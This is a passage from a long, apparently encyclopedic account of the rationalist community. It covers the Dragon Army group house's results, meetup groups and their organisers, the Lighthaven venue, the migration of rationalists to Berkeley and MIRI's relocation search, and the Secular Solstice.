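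Mowshowitz gave the house a 20% chance of meeting its goals. He put 30% on a failure that taught people something useful, 25% on a gradual slide into an ordinary house and 25% on disaster. He split the disaster estimate into 15% for ordinary household drama and 10% for something frightening and specific to this kind of house.

### Six months in the house

The group spent about six weeks looking for a house and another three moving in, interrupted by CFAR workshops. For roughly the first six weeks in the house, members got up early three times a week to exercise together, and everybody came unless they were ill or away. This was the clearest success of the strict approach. But some members found the early mornings hard, and the sessions did not meet the fitness goals of about half the house. The group declared the exercise a success and moved on to other things. Sabien later thought this was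 a mistake and wished they had kept about four fixed activities for the whole six months.

Other plans lapsed sooner or started late. The weekly meetings with the commander began only after several months, and a programme of three-week trials ended after three overlapping trials. Late in the experiment, a member asked whether the house had any standards at all. Sabien answered that it did not and that this was his fault. He had never checked whether people were putting in the twenty or so hours a week they had promised.

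The house kept up its Tuesday dinners. Members also liked "effort exchange", in which two people spent about half an hour working for a third and then swapped roles, often to get through housework. But in the last two months, many drifted back to the friends they had before.

Sabien used four characters to describe what went wrong, and different members played them at different times. The White Knight assumed everyone had agreed to hunt stag, worked hard, and felt betrayed when others did not. The others resented being judged by a standard they had never accepted. A burnt-out White Knight often became the Black Knight, who did exactly what they had promised and no more. The Red Knight avoided open-ended promises for fear of coercion. The Ghost stayed behind a closed door, worked fourteen-hour days, or disappeared for days.

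On the first evening, Sabien asked members to accept two principles that he could later hold them to. The Red Knight objected that they were too vague, and Sabien failed to establish them. He concluded that he should have insisted on them or encouraged the Red Knight to leave. Readers who had worried about vague obligations to a commander could equally see the objection as a member using the kind of protection they had asked for.

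Sabien graded the house B- compared with what an ordinary rationalist house would have been, and D- compared with the charter and the best version he could realistically imagine. He gave himself a D. The ten other members averaged C+, with individual grades from D- to B+.

The grades prompted a LessWrong discussion, *dragon army retrospective*, in which one resident called the house 10 to 30% better than one the same people would have formed without a clear structure. The resident also called it basically a failure by its own charter, and expected to stay for a next stage that would look more like a regular rationalist house. Even 30% is far below the threefold improvement Sabien had proposed.

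### What the commander lacked

Sabien thought he had given too few orders. He had held back to avoid upsetting the half of the house that wanted less structure, which disappointed the half that had joined for the structure. His only penalties short of expulsion were push-ups and a $5 donation. He also wished he had arranged for another group house to take in people who wanted to leave after three or four months. Because he did not want anyone to worry about losing their home, he had kept members who did not fit.

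A commenter in the LessWrong discussion offered the simpler explanation that Sabien had no real power. An army houses its recruits, can end their careers, and can easily do without any one of them. At Dragon Army, Sabien and the members shared a lease and its costs. If a member ignored an order, Sabien could exclude them from the game of being an army, but he could not easily remove them from the house. Expelling a member would also have left the others to cover the missing rent. His authority therefore depended on members thinking the game was worth playing.

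A resident confirmed most of this. Some members were not on the lease and some paid little, but anyone who was on the lease and paid a substantial share could have resisted eviction even if everyone else wanted them gone. The resident thought the others would have deferred to Sabien on whom to reject, and that some people would have left voluntarily if there had been an agreed way out.

The commenter noted that free rent would give a commander the power to expel people, though at great expense. It would also revive the danger critics had feared, since a member who could not afford to live elsewhere would find it hard to disobey. Dragon Army's members had a claim on the house and often had friends outside it. Having something to fall back on if they left protected them, but it also weakened the commander.

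### How much one house can show

The experiment gives fairly good evidence about particular mechanisms. A fixed time and a clear expectation got about ten people out of bed three mornings a week for six weeks, but push-ups did not keep the rest of the programme going. Members and critics broadly agreed, for different reasons, that the house needed an easier way to leave.

The grades are weaker evidence. Sabien graded his own project, and the resident who estimated a 10 to 30% gain was planning to stay. Both compared Dragon Army with a hypothetical house where the same people lived together without the charter. Sabien had also chosen about ten of the twenty people who came to the trial weekend, so some of the benefit may have come from his choice of housemates. He reported no finished project outside the house that others could judge.

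One house is not enough to tell which omission mattered most. Sabien became more convinced that the group had needed more salutes, jargon and small rituals. A resident replied that about three obviously important things and six others of uncertain importance had not happened, so the house would have failed whether or not rituals mattered. Sabien answered that he had suspected the problem from early on and that armies use rituals for this purpose. That makes his theory plausible, but testing it would require comparing several such houses.

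The safety record has the same limits. Sabien pointed out that none of the disasters his harshest critics predicted had occurred, and he doubted they would admit they had been wrong. One critic who visited stopped thinking the house was dangerous, partly because the residents seemed able to stand up to strong personalities. But even if such a house had a one-in-four chance of disaster, as Mowshowitz estimated, three out of four would avoid one. The outcome is strong evidence against the view that abuse was nearly certain, but only weak evidence that the house was no riskier than an ordinary one. Former members of some other closed groups in the community say those groups did become abusive.

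The house that reassured the visitor was also milder than the one in the charter. Sabien advised his past self to give more orders, impose heavier penalties, encourage sceptical members to leave and make it easier for anyone unhappy to go. Nobody in Dragon Army lived under those conditions, so its six months without serious harm are weak evidence of how safe such a house would be.

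## Meetup groups around the world

A local meetup takes an evening, compared with the roughly 90 hours a month that Dragon Army asked of each member, and anyone who dislikes it can stop going. LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities (topic)*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the oldest group, New York's, to 2009, the year the forum opened.

### How a group starts

Twice a year Scott Alexander advertises meetups on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a round called Meetups Everywhere. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), he asked volunteers to submit a form with a place, a date and a contact address. The host then brings a sign saying "ACX Meetup". Alexander recommended parks for large groups and cafes or apartments for small ones. He warned that a bar might turn away students and parents with children, and that the address of anyone hosting at home would be published online.

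Conversation at a meetup needs little planning. Guests can write topics on their nametags, or pick up cards with questions such as how many feet of giraffe neck there are in the world. Alexander advised against compulsory activities. He also encouraged people to volunteer as hosts even if they lacked experience or enthusiasm, reasoning that a reluctant host was better than none.

He thinks that once someone has hosted, other people start to defer to them and avoid organising anything themselves, for fear of interfering. He therefore thinks hosts who don't want to continue should ask the whole group whether somebody else will take over. *Consider participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports from interviews with organisers that many groups got going at one of these rounds, when enough people came for the first time. The interviews covered existing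 groups, so they can't show how many first meetings didn't lead to a lasting group.

Some meetups draw few guests or none. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten hosted one in Bloomington, Indiana, and nobody came. Another meetup, in a town of 1,500, had two guests, the host's wife and a man from 400 miles away. Skyler Crossman, who coordinates the meetup rounds, usually tells doubtful volunteers to try anyway. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if a meetup fails, the host has spent an hour in a coffee shop with a book.

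### An evening in Waterloo

A group that meets every week needs more structure. In Kitchener-Waterloo, two university cities in Ontario, an organiser who writes as jenn has run meetups since 2019. *Meetups Notes (Q1 2025)* (jenn, 2025) describes a season of them. She usually sets readings of no more than 5,000 words and writes questions to start the discussion. She also held a research session on microplastics, a class on grocery shopping taught by a member, and a book swap for the tenth anniversary of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

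For one meetup, jenn assigned a 2021 essay by Elizabeth Sandifer that criticised Scott Alexander. The essay had made her angry the first time she read it and thoughtful the second. She began with a show of hands. Half the room supported Alexander, a quarter were more against him than for Sandifer, and a quarter were in the middle. If one side had dominated, jenn would have argued for the other, since an organiser's opinion carries extra weight. Instead, she sent the two camps to separate tables and mixed them halfway through.

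Much of the discussion was about "Untitled", an old post in which Alexander criticised feminists. Older members explained to younger ones what online arguments about feminism had been like when he wrote it. jenn had admired the post at first and thought less of it each time she reread it, but she left with a more nuanced view. The only recorded complaint was that all the cheese ended up on the pro-Alexander side when the group split, so she planned to put the food on the kitchen counter next time.

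Turnout depended heavily on the topic. The New Year meetup, where people reviewed the past year and made plans, drew three tables of five or six people. More than 20 people came to discuss the ethics of sexual desire, most without replying to the invitation, while very few came to discuss microplastics.

### Regulars, readings and burnout

By the end of 2025 jenn had run about a hundred meetups in two years. In *Do not accommodate people who don't do the readings* (2025) she argued that a host should be a "benevolent dictator", since otherwise some guest will take control and do it worse. She splits groups of more than eight because many people can't get into the conversation in a larger group. She also asks talkative guests to speak less, for example by 50%. She thinks rationalists accept this request from an organiser, though most other people would find it bizarre.

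Her insistence on readings differs from Alexander's advice against compulsory activities because the two host for different purposes. His rounds are meant to attract strangers. In a small weekly group, jenn argues, people who haven't read the text limit the discussion to what they can follow, and the others then stop doing the reading. She lets newcomers come once without having done it. For contentious subjects she admits only people who have attended at least three meetups within a few months, which protects the discussion but leaves newcomers fewer meetups to attend.

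The right amount of rigour also depends on why people come. Jas, a New York organiser, ran sessions based on CFAR's workbook of reasoning exercises. In *Cultivating Gardens*, a 2026 dialogue with jenn, Jas recalled that these drew far fewer people than a fellow organiser's evenings on subjects such as financial options, which led Jas to suspect that people weren't there for the rationality.

Crossman plans meetups around his own preferences. Writing as Screwtape in *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, he said the Boston group met on Wednesdays because that day suited him, in a bar he found easy to reach. He has run two meetups that nobody attended, one of them a reading of a rationalist *Hamlet* that he intended to schedule again.

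Both organisers worry more about exhaustion than about dull evenings. jenn considers burnout the greatest danger to a group and would rather a city had mediocre meetups for decades than excellent ones for two years, so she stopped arranging beds for her weekend events. Groups are fragile because so much depends on one person, and some organisers leave for Berkeley. jenn took over the Waterloo group when the previous organiser moved to Toronto, and in 2026 she was planning to move there herself and start another group.

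Groups can also end as their members get older. A longtime member in Ottawa said an earlier group there dissolved when everyone started marrying and having children. The present one has lasted more than a decade. jenn first met other rationalists there as an intern, and she wondered whether she would have stayed if the old group had survived and she had found herself among forty-year-olds.

### How many cities and how many people

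The number of cities has changed little in recent years. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) listed 205 cities, and *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) listed 171. The next four rounds each listed more than 180: *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2025* (2025), *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) that autumn, *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) and the autumn 2026 list.

These counts are of planned meetups. In spring 2026 one Astral Codex Ten reader turned up on a date that the host had entered only as a placeholder, and there was no event. The lists also miss some groups. A group in San Francisco met every month, but the city was missing from the first version that spring because nobody had submitted the form. Crossman often removes listings within 30 to 60 minutes of each other so that an area has one large meetup. That spring's round covered 31 American states, and he thought a little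 over twenty of them had groups that met more than twice a year.

Alexander tells hosts to expect from zero to over a hundred people, with the most in large American cities with universities or technology firms and the fewest in countries where English isn't the main language. In Leipzig, three of the 23 members of the group's online chat came to the spring 2026 meetup. They practised walking on stilts, used a trampoline and discussed AI risk.

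The organisers have published averages only for older surveys. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* (mingyuan, 2017) summarises reports from 43 events in the 2017 round, about two thirds of those held. Attendance ranged from 3 to about 50, with a mean of 16.7. mingyuan suspected that hosts of unsuccessful meetups were less likely to report, so the true mean was probably lower. Of the 43 cities, 25 had at least tentative plans to meet again.

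Two years later, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) put total attendance at almost 1,500. Alexander estimated that a city's advertised meetup drew about 2.3 times as many people as its usual one. The ratio was 6.1 where he attended and 1.6 elsewhere, so much of the increase came from readers who wanted to meet him. The ratios are rough, because many organisers had only a vague idea of their normal attendance.

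At the 2017 mean attendance, 180 meetups would draw about 3,000 people. That mean is probably too high now, so a reasonable guess for a recent round is 1,500 to 3,000. That is several times the few hundred people at the core of the Bay Area scene, but most meetup attendees see each other far less often.

### Help for organisers

Crossman keeps the spreadsheets, advises new hosts and handles complaints that local organisers can't settle. He jokingly describes himself as a "meetup czar" who lives on grants and too many second jobs. He can reimburse hosts for food, drinks and nametags, though Alexander warned in 2026 that repayment would be slower than the year before.

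LessWrong's members have also written a lot of advice on running meetups. The forum's index includes guides to choosing a venue, greeting guests and finding a second organiser, and announcements of retreats for organisers in Europe and Asia. LessWrong's *Meetups (specific examples)* collects activities that any group can copy, and jenn now writes her meetup posts so that others can reuse them.

After a round of meetups, the difficulty is getting strangers to return. In October 2025, Crossman sent Boston's newcomers a survey and an invitation to play board games at a brewery (*Post-ACX Everywhere Welcomes, and October Events*, 2025). Local contacts help with the venue. The Chicago group held its May 2026 social upstairs in a gym owned by someone named Todd (*May Social Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*, 2026).

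### Weekends that connect the groups

Some events draw people from several cities. Organisers have announced a LessWrong Community Weekend in Europe every year from 2022 to 2026, and people apply to attend. Crossman runs the US East Coast megameetup each December, where attendees sleep in a hostel. His account of the applause suggests that more than a hundred people attended in 2025.

He opened that weekend by telling everyone to introduce themselves to three strangers. They asked each one's name and home city, and then a third question that changed each time. They asked the last stranger for the formula for Bayes' theorem, which he had just told everyone. He wanted people to make friends and learn some rationality.

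Friendships from these weekends can lead people to move. Crossman liked the people he met at a megameetup almost a decade ago so much that he moved to their city, and he later hosted local meetups in their group house.

LessOnline, held at Lighthaven each spring, brings together the bloggers and commenters of the rationalist websites. Readers who know each other only from arguments online can meet there, even if their city has no meetup group.

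### Lighthaven

Lighthaven covers much of a city block in Berkeley. According to The New York Times, it has five buildings, one with seven bedrooms, and a synthetic-grass park with electric fire pits and room for 200 people. The price was $16.5 million, according to property records. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried provided the money, according to a legal complaint, and Bankman-Fried's contribution paid the deposit. Lightcone later returned his contribution under a court settlement.

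A local group also meets at the venue on Tuesday evenings to discuss the Sequences or other LessWrong posts. M-A Chronicle, a high school newspaper, sent two reporters on 28 October 2025, when the reading was a guide to interior decorating. A host joked that the taser, supposedly the penalty for not doing the reading, wouldn't be used because there were guests. People first talked in small groups. One man said that friends elsewhere tell him he thinks too much about light bulbs, while people at the meetup congratulate him on it. Another group soon moved on from decorating and agreed that cities should pump food to homes through pipes.

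AI came up even at a meetup about lamps. One participant carried a badge reading "P(doom) > 25%", meaning that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 25%. Another, who came partly for the company, guessed that someone in the room put it at 95% or more, though he did not share such views. He estimated that rationalism was 40% about AI.

People who come to Lighthaven for a reading group, a conference or a summer research programme can meet people who came for one of the others. Jas thinks many people have discovered the community through the venue's events since about 2022, whereas earlier newcomers came through Alexander's blog. Some guests insist they are not rationalists. Jas and jenn now see a loose scene around the community. They think it is too large for everyone to be a friend of a friend, so it is less able to rely on trust.

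#### "Plz Don't Kill Us"

Nearly 60 video creators, many of them beginners, lived at Lighthaven in July 2026 to take part in "Plz Don't Kill Us". Aella, a writer and amateur data scientist, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at the venue, organised it, and MIRI paid part of the cost. Participants had to make a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, as long as it was not needlessly cruel or carelessly false.

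The organisers thought that AI safety researchers explained themselves badly to the public. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the residents, told Transformer that outsiders distrust the people warning about AI because those people are also among its keenest users. The residents, several of them young women interested in fashion, were unlike Lighthaven's usual crowd.

Yet the organisers urged residents not to feel obliged to mention AI. They hoped that creators who kept their own style would win their audiences' trust, and that some would become famous enough to help later. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," Fernandez said. Letting residents choose their subjects probably reduced the pressure, but people living rent-free among mentors such as Yudkowsky could still guess which opinions would please their hosts. The stated aim is also hard to test,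 because a creator who never mentions AI after a free month in Berkeley may still help later or may never do so.

At a Saturday party on the property, guests volunteered for unpleasant experiences, and some took turns being waterboarded. Nobody was hurt, according to Transformer, and Fernandez said the organisers learned of the waterboarding only afterwards.

#### A sceptic's evening

*Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), an article in the Oakland Review of Books, gives a much less friendly account of the place. Cassie Thornton and a friend went to an event there on a Monday evening, for what they called "anthropology". The event was for people afraid that AI would kill them. She noticed the soft hands, the craft drinks and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000, and she thought the panellists talked about AI as parents talk about a naughty toddler. Posters advertised a march to demand a pause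 in AI development.

The moderator said 500 people were present. Thornton put the number at about seventy, and later at thirty. When the moderator asked sceptics of existential risk to raise their hands, she and her friend did, and the organisers sent them to another room with one of the panellists. She thought this was meant to keep doubters from complicating the evening. The organisers could also have been trying to give them a proper discussion, and moving people into small groups is standard practice at rationalist meetups.

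Thornton writes as a satirist who had come to be disturbed, so her descriptions of the guests are less reliable than her observations of what happened. The gap between 500 and 70 is too wide for her mood to explain, and it is a reason for caution about attendance figures that come only from a host.

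## Why rationalists moved to Berkeley and what other cities lost

Some local meetup organizers eventually move to Berkeley. Rationalists have argued for years about whether this migration strengthened the community by bringing its most committed members together or weakened it by removing the people who kept groups in other cities going.

### How the pull grew

Rationalists moved to Berkeley first of all for jobs. MIRI seems to have moved to the Bay Area partly to be near its donors, and CFAR started there, so people who wanted to work on AI safety or teach reasoning had an obvious place to go. Oliver Habryka moved for that reason, according to mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020). He has said he probably wouldn't have relaunched LessWrong if he hadn't known Vaniver, another rationalist, socially.

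New organisations gave later arrivals more places to work. By 2020 Habryka and mingyuan, who was then at MIRI, had each worked for four rationalist or EA organisations. Investors were also nearby. In a 2018 exchange, one rationalist complained that Bay Area investors don't take founders based elsewhere seriously. Another replied that distance explained most of this, because working with faraway partners is more trouble.

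Friends and partners then became a reason to move in their own right. Suppose someone has six close friends at home and four in Berkeley. If one of the six moves to Berkeley, they have five in each place. Each move gives the friends left behind less reason to stay and more reason to go, so the process can continue without anybody planning it.

Some people did recruit, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, who lived in New York, complained in 2018 that Berkeley rationalists tried to recruit him and his wife at every opportunity, most recently the day before. *Changes in Community Dynamics* (Gaensbauer, 2022) quotes a rationalist who found the recruitment "very aggressive" and felt that anyone unwilling to move didn't count as really rational.

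CFAR's workshops could leave people discouraged about their home cities. In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), Evan Gaensbauer, an organiser in Vancouver, wrote that friends of his spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and persuaded others to attend workshops. They all came home inspired, then became depressed because they believed they could not recreate Berkeley in Vancouver. One reader replied that people who lived in Berkeley had the same slump, since the thriving community Gaensbauer imagined existed only at the workshops. Another said that any good workshop or summer camp has this effect. If they were right, some people moved to Berkeley because of a feeling that the workshops had produced.

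The Bay Area also had a large university and well-paid programming jobs, so some of the rationalists who moved would probably have ended up there even without the community.

### What a local group loses

An example with invented figures shows why a few departures can hurt a group so much. Suppose a group has twenty members. Five are committed and attend 80% of the meetups, while the other fifteen attend 20%. On average, four committed members and three others come, for a turnout of seven. If the five committed members move to Berkeley, the group loses a quarter of its members, but average turnout falls from seven to three.

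The damage could be greater than that, since the five probably include whoever books the room, and the others may lose interest if only three people come. It could also be smaller. Scott Alexander has noticed that people hold back from organising while someone else is doing it, so an occasional visitor may take over once the host leaves.

A group's survival depends largely on how quickly it can replace the people it loses. If the invented group gains one committed member from its occasional visitors each year and loses two, it will run out of committed members in five years. If it loses only one each year, it can keep sending people to Berkeley as long as new visitors arrive. Gaensbauer thought that many real groups were losing people faster than they could replace them.

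Gaensbauer's main examples were Melbourne, Seattle and Vancouver. Melbourne had successful charities, start-ups and shared houses before most of its core members left for the Bay Area, many of them to work on existential risk. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, told him she felt uneasy that a whole generation had left at once. The Melbourne community survived, but he considered it a lucky exception.

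Gaensbauer described a severe exodus from Seattle, but the founder of the city's rationality reading group, who left in late 2016, replied that others had taken it over and that, to their knowledge, the group had never had a significant break. The two accounts could both be true if the city lost many of its rationalists but kept one well-run weekly event.

Fewer people left Vancouver, because Canadians find it hard to settle permanently in the United States. The group still suffered, as some members drifted into local effective altruist organisations and others lost touch. By 2018 Gaensbauer thought it was doing better than ever, because members had stopped assuming that Berkeley had already figured out community life and started developing their own group.

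A longtime member of another group said that friends had moved away, the newcomers were about ten years younger, and the member no longer wanted to look after people who would leave for Berkeley as soon as they became capable. Mowshowitz similarly said that he had stopped putting effort into New York's community because whatever he built would be lost to Berkeley. Another New Yorker disagreed. After a CFAR workshop in March 2018, he had helped find a penthouse for meetups and host a famous writer, and he thought such work was worth the effort by the following Tuesday. He also pointed out that people moved in both directions, and that his wife had come to New York from the Bay Area.

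These accounts show that some groups suffered badly, but they come from a few cities and include almost no attendance figures. Organisers whose friends had moved away also had more reason to write than those whose groups carried on.

### Berkeley's culture and the dispute over the mission

Sarah Constantin, a Berkeley rationalist who worked in drug development, started a wider argument when she published *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017). She thought the Berkeley community's core value, in practice, was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She liked this and wanted to raise children there, on a street where her friends were her neighbours. But she thought the community was bad at projects meant to achieve something in the outside world.

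Constantin blamed this on a conflict between two kinds of group. A company or research team has to turn away people who can't do the work, while a community exists for its current members and can't replace them with better ones. AI research needs the strongest computer scientists available, whatever their social circle, and living near AI researchers doesn't make anyone better at babysitting or settling quarrels between housemates. She therefore advised people with goals beyond the community to look for colleagues outside it and judge them by their track records.

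She also doubted that a close community made its members more rational. She first recalled that they did no better than other educated people on a test of reasoning, but then corrected herself, because LessWrong users in a 2012 survey had done significantly better on questions about cognitive biases than the participants in the original studies. Respondents may have seen such questions before, so the result is only weak evidence that the forum improved their reasoning.

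Mowshowitz accepted Constantin's description and was horrified by it. In *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), he drew on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thought every great city encourages a particular ambition, such as getting richer in New York or living better in Berkeley. Mowshowitz feared that the rationalists had absorbed Berkeley's values. He wrote that many of the most capable members were "hollowing out and devastating" their local groups to join a community that was losing interest in saving the world.

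He admitted that he lived elsewhere and was relying on Constantin's account. Another reader had told Constantin that the community was still something like a club, held together by agreement with the Sequences. She replied that this might have been true in 2012 but no longer was.

Constantin and Mowshowitz disagreed most about whether a shared culture helps people do ambitious work. Constantin thought it narrowed the choice of colleagues and led people to mistake friendship for competence. Mowshowitz thought ordinary institutions reward people for being a little less truthful, and that colleagues with rationalist habits could help one another resist that pressure. He wanted the community to keep welcoming outcasts but to reserve its highest honour for work on the mission. Whether he was right probably depends on the project. A drug company can hire from a large pool of trained biologists,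 but in 2017 few people outside these circles took existential risk from AI seriously enough to work on it.

Raymond Arnold, who was driving across the country to move to Berkeley at the time, had a different impression of the city. On each visit he found a "buzz", a sense that saving the world was a normal thing to attempt, and he said this had changed his life. Benjamin Hoffman, who writes as Benquo, was much gloomier about the community's prospects. Gaensbauer thought Hoffman was less fatalistic than his comments sounded, since Hoffman had kept taking part.

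Gaensbauer did not think anyone in Berkeley meant to damage other groups. But he argued that the pattern was dangerous even for someone who valued local groups only as a source of recruits. If enough groups collapsed at once, Berkeley would have nobody to replace members who left, and the community could lose its influence over AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

By 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of this. He thought resentment had faded, partly because rationalists elsewhere had also come to see AI alignment as urgent, and because Bay Area companies were doing so much of the world's advanced AI work. He thought spreading people out might be healthier in theory, but reorganising the community would take too much time. He still worried that local groups would lose organisers faster than they could replace them, now mainly because of effective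 altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports local groups, advertised its grants for organisers as preparation for jobs at larger organisations. Gaensbauer had not run a rationalist group for several years, so he was judging from a distance.

Mowshowitz's fear that Berkeley would make rationalists too comfortable also looks less convincing in hindsight. By the summer of 2022, effective altruists in Berkeley were warning newcomers about gloomy conversations, pressure to work long hours and a scene in which most senior people worked on AI safety.

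### The case for living in one place

In 2020 mingyuan made the fullest case for staying together, despite disliking the Bay Area more than most of its rationalists did. mingyuan estimated the community's size from about 30 group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. At five people each, they held about 190 residents, and if half the community lived in such houses, the total would be about 380. mingyuan rounded this up to at least 400 because nearly 300 people had bought tickets to the 2019 winter solstice celebration. When members played games that involved drawing their social and professional ties, the result was always a single connected network, so moving one part of it would have broken ties.

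People who live near one another can exchange ideas face to face, which mingyuan considered important for teamwork and founding organisations. They can change employers without leaving their friends, and they have a better chance of finding a partner, which makes them happier and probably more productive. A well-known centre also helps with hiring. One commenter on *The rationalist community's location problem* (mingyuan, 2020) pointed out that MIRI could persuade a top programmer to move to the Bay Area more easily than to Phoenix or Blackpool.

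A big city can also protect people from the community. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quoted, observed that a programmer in the Bay Area can find another job without moving or making new friends. In a rural settlement with nothing but MIRI, anybody who fell out with colleagues would need a new job, a new home and new friends all at once. This benefit is smaller for people without marketable skills, and high rents reduce it further.

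Several readers doubted the case for concentration. One thought that living in a bubble could easily make people worse at finding the truth. Another feared that if every rationalist moved to the same place, the movement would end up as a minor regional cult. A third pointed out that people could benefit from the community's ideas without joining it. mingyuan conceded that local groups might have been stronger if Berkeley had not drawn members away.

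A commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* thought concentration was better for getting work done and dispersion better for recruiting, since it would help to have a healthy group near every major university. This explains much of the disagreement, because people trying to hire that month would notice Berkeley's advantages, while organisers elsewhere would be more aware of the work that went into developing the person they hired.

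### Mission and village

Arnold tried to improve Berkeley's community from within. In 2017 he started Project Hufflepuff, named after the Hogwarts house known for loyalty and hard work, to encourage rationalists to be more reliable and look after one another. He later distinguished between the "mission", securing a good future for humanity, and the "village", the neighbours and friends who help one another live well. A village has to make room for people who contribute nothing to the mission. Constantin had wanted to keep these purposes apart, but Arnold hoped each could support the other. In his earlier comment to her, he had said that people should be able to work on making their home nicer without feeling they were doing something wrong.

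By 2017 the village had shared houses, early forms of mutual aid and dispute resolution, and plans for a Baugruppe and a centre for children learning outside school. In 2018 it had a community centre, the Berkeley REACH, where a panel later heard complaints about members.

The founder of REACH applied to CEA for money, but CEA turned her down. She said other applicants had longer track records and clearer measures of success, and that she would collect data and try again. Mowshowitz compared this to a bank that lends only to people who don't need a loan. He thought making a small grant would have been much less risky for CEA than spending personal savings is for a founder. Hoffman said CEA owed REACH nothing, and that Bay Area residents should pay for their own local amenities.

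Gaensbauer thought these complaints would seem hollow to rationalists in other cities, who felt that Berkeley had drained their groups and given little back. He compared Berkeley to a capital city that recruits citizens from across the country and then owes them support. The comparison is imperfect because the Berkeley community had no treasury or government, and the residents who benefited from newcomers were often struggling to pay for their own meeting place.

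### The pandemic and MIRI's search for a new home

Covid-19 briefly made moving the whole community seem possible. By September 2020, most of the rationalist houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved. People could work from anywhere and couldn't see their friends anyway. But nobody agreed on where to go. Past suggestions had included Prague, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from". One commenter proposed copying the Free State Project, in which libertarians pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 of them had signed.

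MIRI was considering a move, and rural New Hampshire was one option. mingyuan and some housemates went through the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI there. mingyuan recommended staying in the Bay Area, with Boston as the second choice in the United States and Oxford as the best place abroad.

In May 2021 MIRI announced that it would probably leave Berkeley. It wanted a quiet campus of at least 20 acres, close to nature but within reach of a city, where researchers could think unusually clearly. After hundreds of hours of searching, its favourite areas were near Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York. MIRI gave a 50% chance that it would move to one of these areas or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance that it would largely give up on a campus and choose a city such as Reno.

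Readers worried most about hiring. An employee of Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, thought both towns were too far from major cities, especially for people whose partners also needed jobs. MIRI eventually decided to stay because it had become less certain of its research strategy and did not want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would need in a few years. It also worried about isolation and dark winters in Bellingham and about Lyme disease around Peekskill. It still planned to rely less on its Berkeley office and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

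Berkeley filled up again in the summer of 2022, when training programmes brought in effective altruists from many countries. About 140 people had access to Lightcone's shared offices that summer, though only about 40 used them in a given week. An index of Bay Area posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists announcements that Lightcone was closing those offices, that Lighthaven was open for bookings, and that FAR Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety, was starting.

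### Other cities since the argument

Most people interested in these ideas never moved to Berkeley. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, 100 of 1,163 respondents lived in the Bay Area, more than in any other city but under 9%. A commenter on *Say Nay to the Bay as the Default* thought Washington, New York, Boston and London had become centres simply because graduates wanted to live there, and was trying to build another centre in Austin.

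Deliberately creating a second centre has been harder. The Kernel Project tried to start one in Manchester, England, and wrote a manifesto to distinguish it from Berkeley. One participant in the 2020 discussions thought rationalists lacked people who wanted to be something like a local pastor, because the leading organisations preferred to work on AI safety or train researchers. The most promising plans this participant had seen came from parents who wanted good neighbourhoods for their children.

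In 2025 and 2026 several other groups looked healthy, including those in Waterloo, Ottawa, Boston and New York. The number of cities planning meetups has held roughly steady, but that doesn't show whether Seattle and Melbourne regained the members they lost.

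## Secular Solstice and other rituals

Some rationalists travel long distances to Berkeley each December for the Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and speeches about the darkest time of the year. Anna Tchetchetkine, who co-directs its choir, has friends who come from Paris and Berlin for it, and she compares the season to a pilgrimage. Nearly 500 people attended on 6 December 2025, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*.

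### From a New York apartment to a theatre

Raymond Arnold, who later started Project Hufflepuff in Berkeley, held the first Secular Solstice in New York in December 2011. He had grown up Catholic, and every Christmas Eve more than 20 members of his family sang carols and told stories for hours. He loved these evenings but no longer believed the words, and he wanted songs of equal weight about things he thought were true.

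About 20 people came to the apartment, which was lit by plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers. The programme honoured the builders of Stonehenge, who lined up its stones with the sun at the solstices. It also borrowed monsters from H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories take place in a universe indifferent to humans. Arnold included the monsters for fun, much as his family sang about Santa Claus before singing "Silent Night". Later programmes largely dropped them.

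In *Solstice, Then And Now*, Werbos counts a 2013 event as the first official Secular Solstice. The next year, a crowdfunding campaign for the New York event passed its $7,500 goal, and groups in Seattle, San Diego and Leipzig planned their own events. Alex Altair, who had attended a solstice in a San Francisco home, helped bring the celebration to a public hall in Oakland. His announcement, *The Bay Area Solstice*, promised bean bag chairs, a campfire and chocolates "in case of dementors", a Harry Potter reference. Arnold wrote in *State of the Solstice 2014* that he had finally attended a solstice he wasn't responsible for.

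Arnold had hoped that atheists in general would adopt the holiday, and he hired professional musicians to make the New York event welcoming to them. This was awkward at times. In *State of the Solstice NY Event Upcoming*, from 2015, he repeated a friend's parody of the previous year's event, in which the bandleader tells everyone they are awesome and Arnold tells them "Everyone you love will die screaming". He thought the parody was exaggerated but accurate.

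The solstice remains largely a rationalist holiday, though it has spread as far as Russia and New Zealand. *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective* (2025) covers the city's tenth solstice. Many gatherings are still small. *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* describes 12 people around a living-room table, reading lyrics from a laptop.

### The ceremony, step by step

Arnold wrote a guide for organisers on the holiday's website, Secular Solstice. The evening lasts about two hours, three quarters of it music, and moves from light to darkness and back. He wanted people to face the hardest truths they knew without comforting lies, and to come out stronger.

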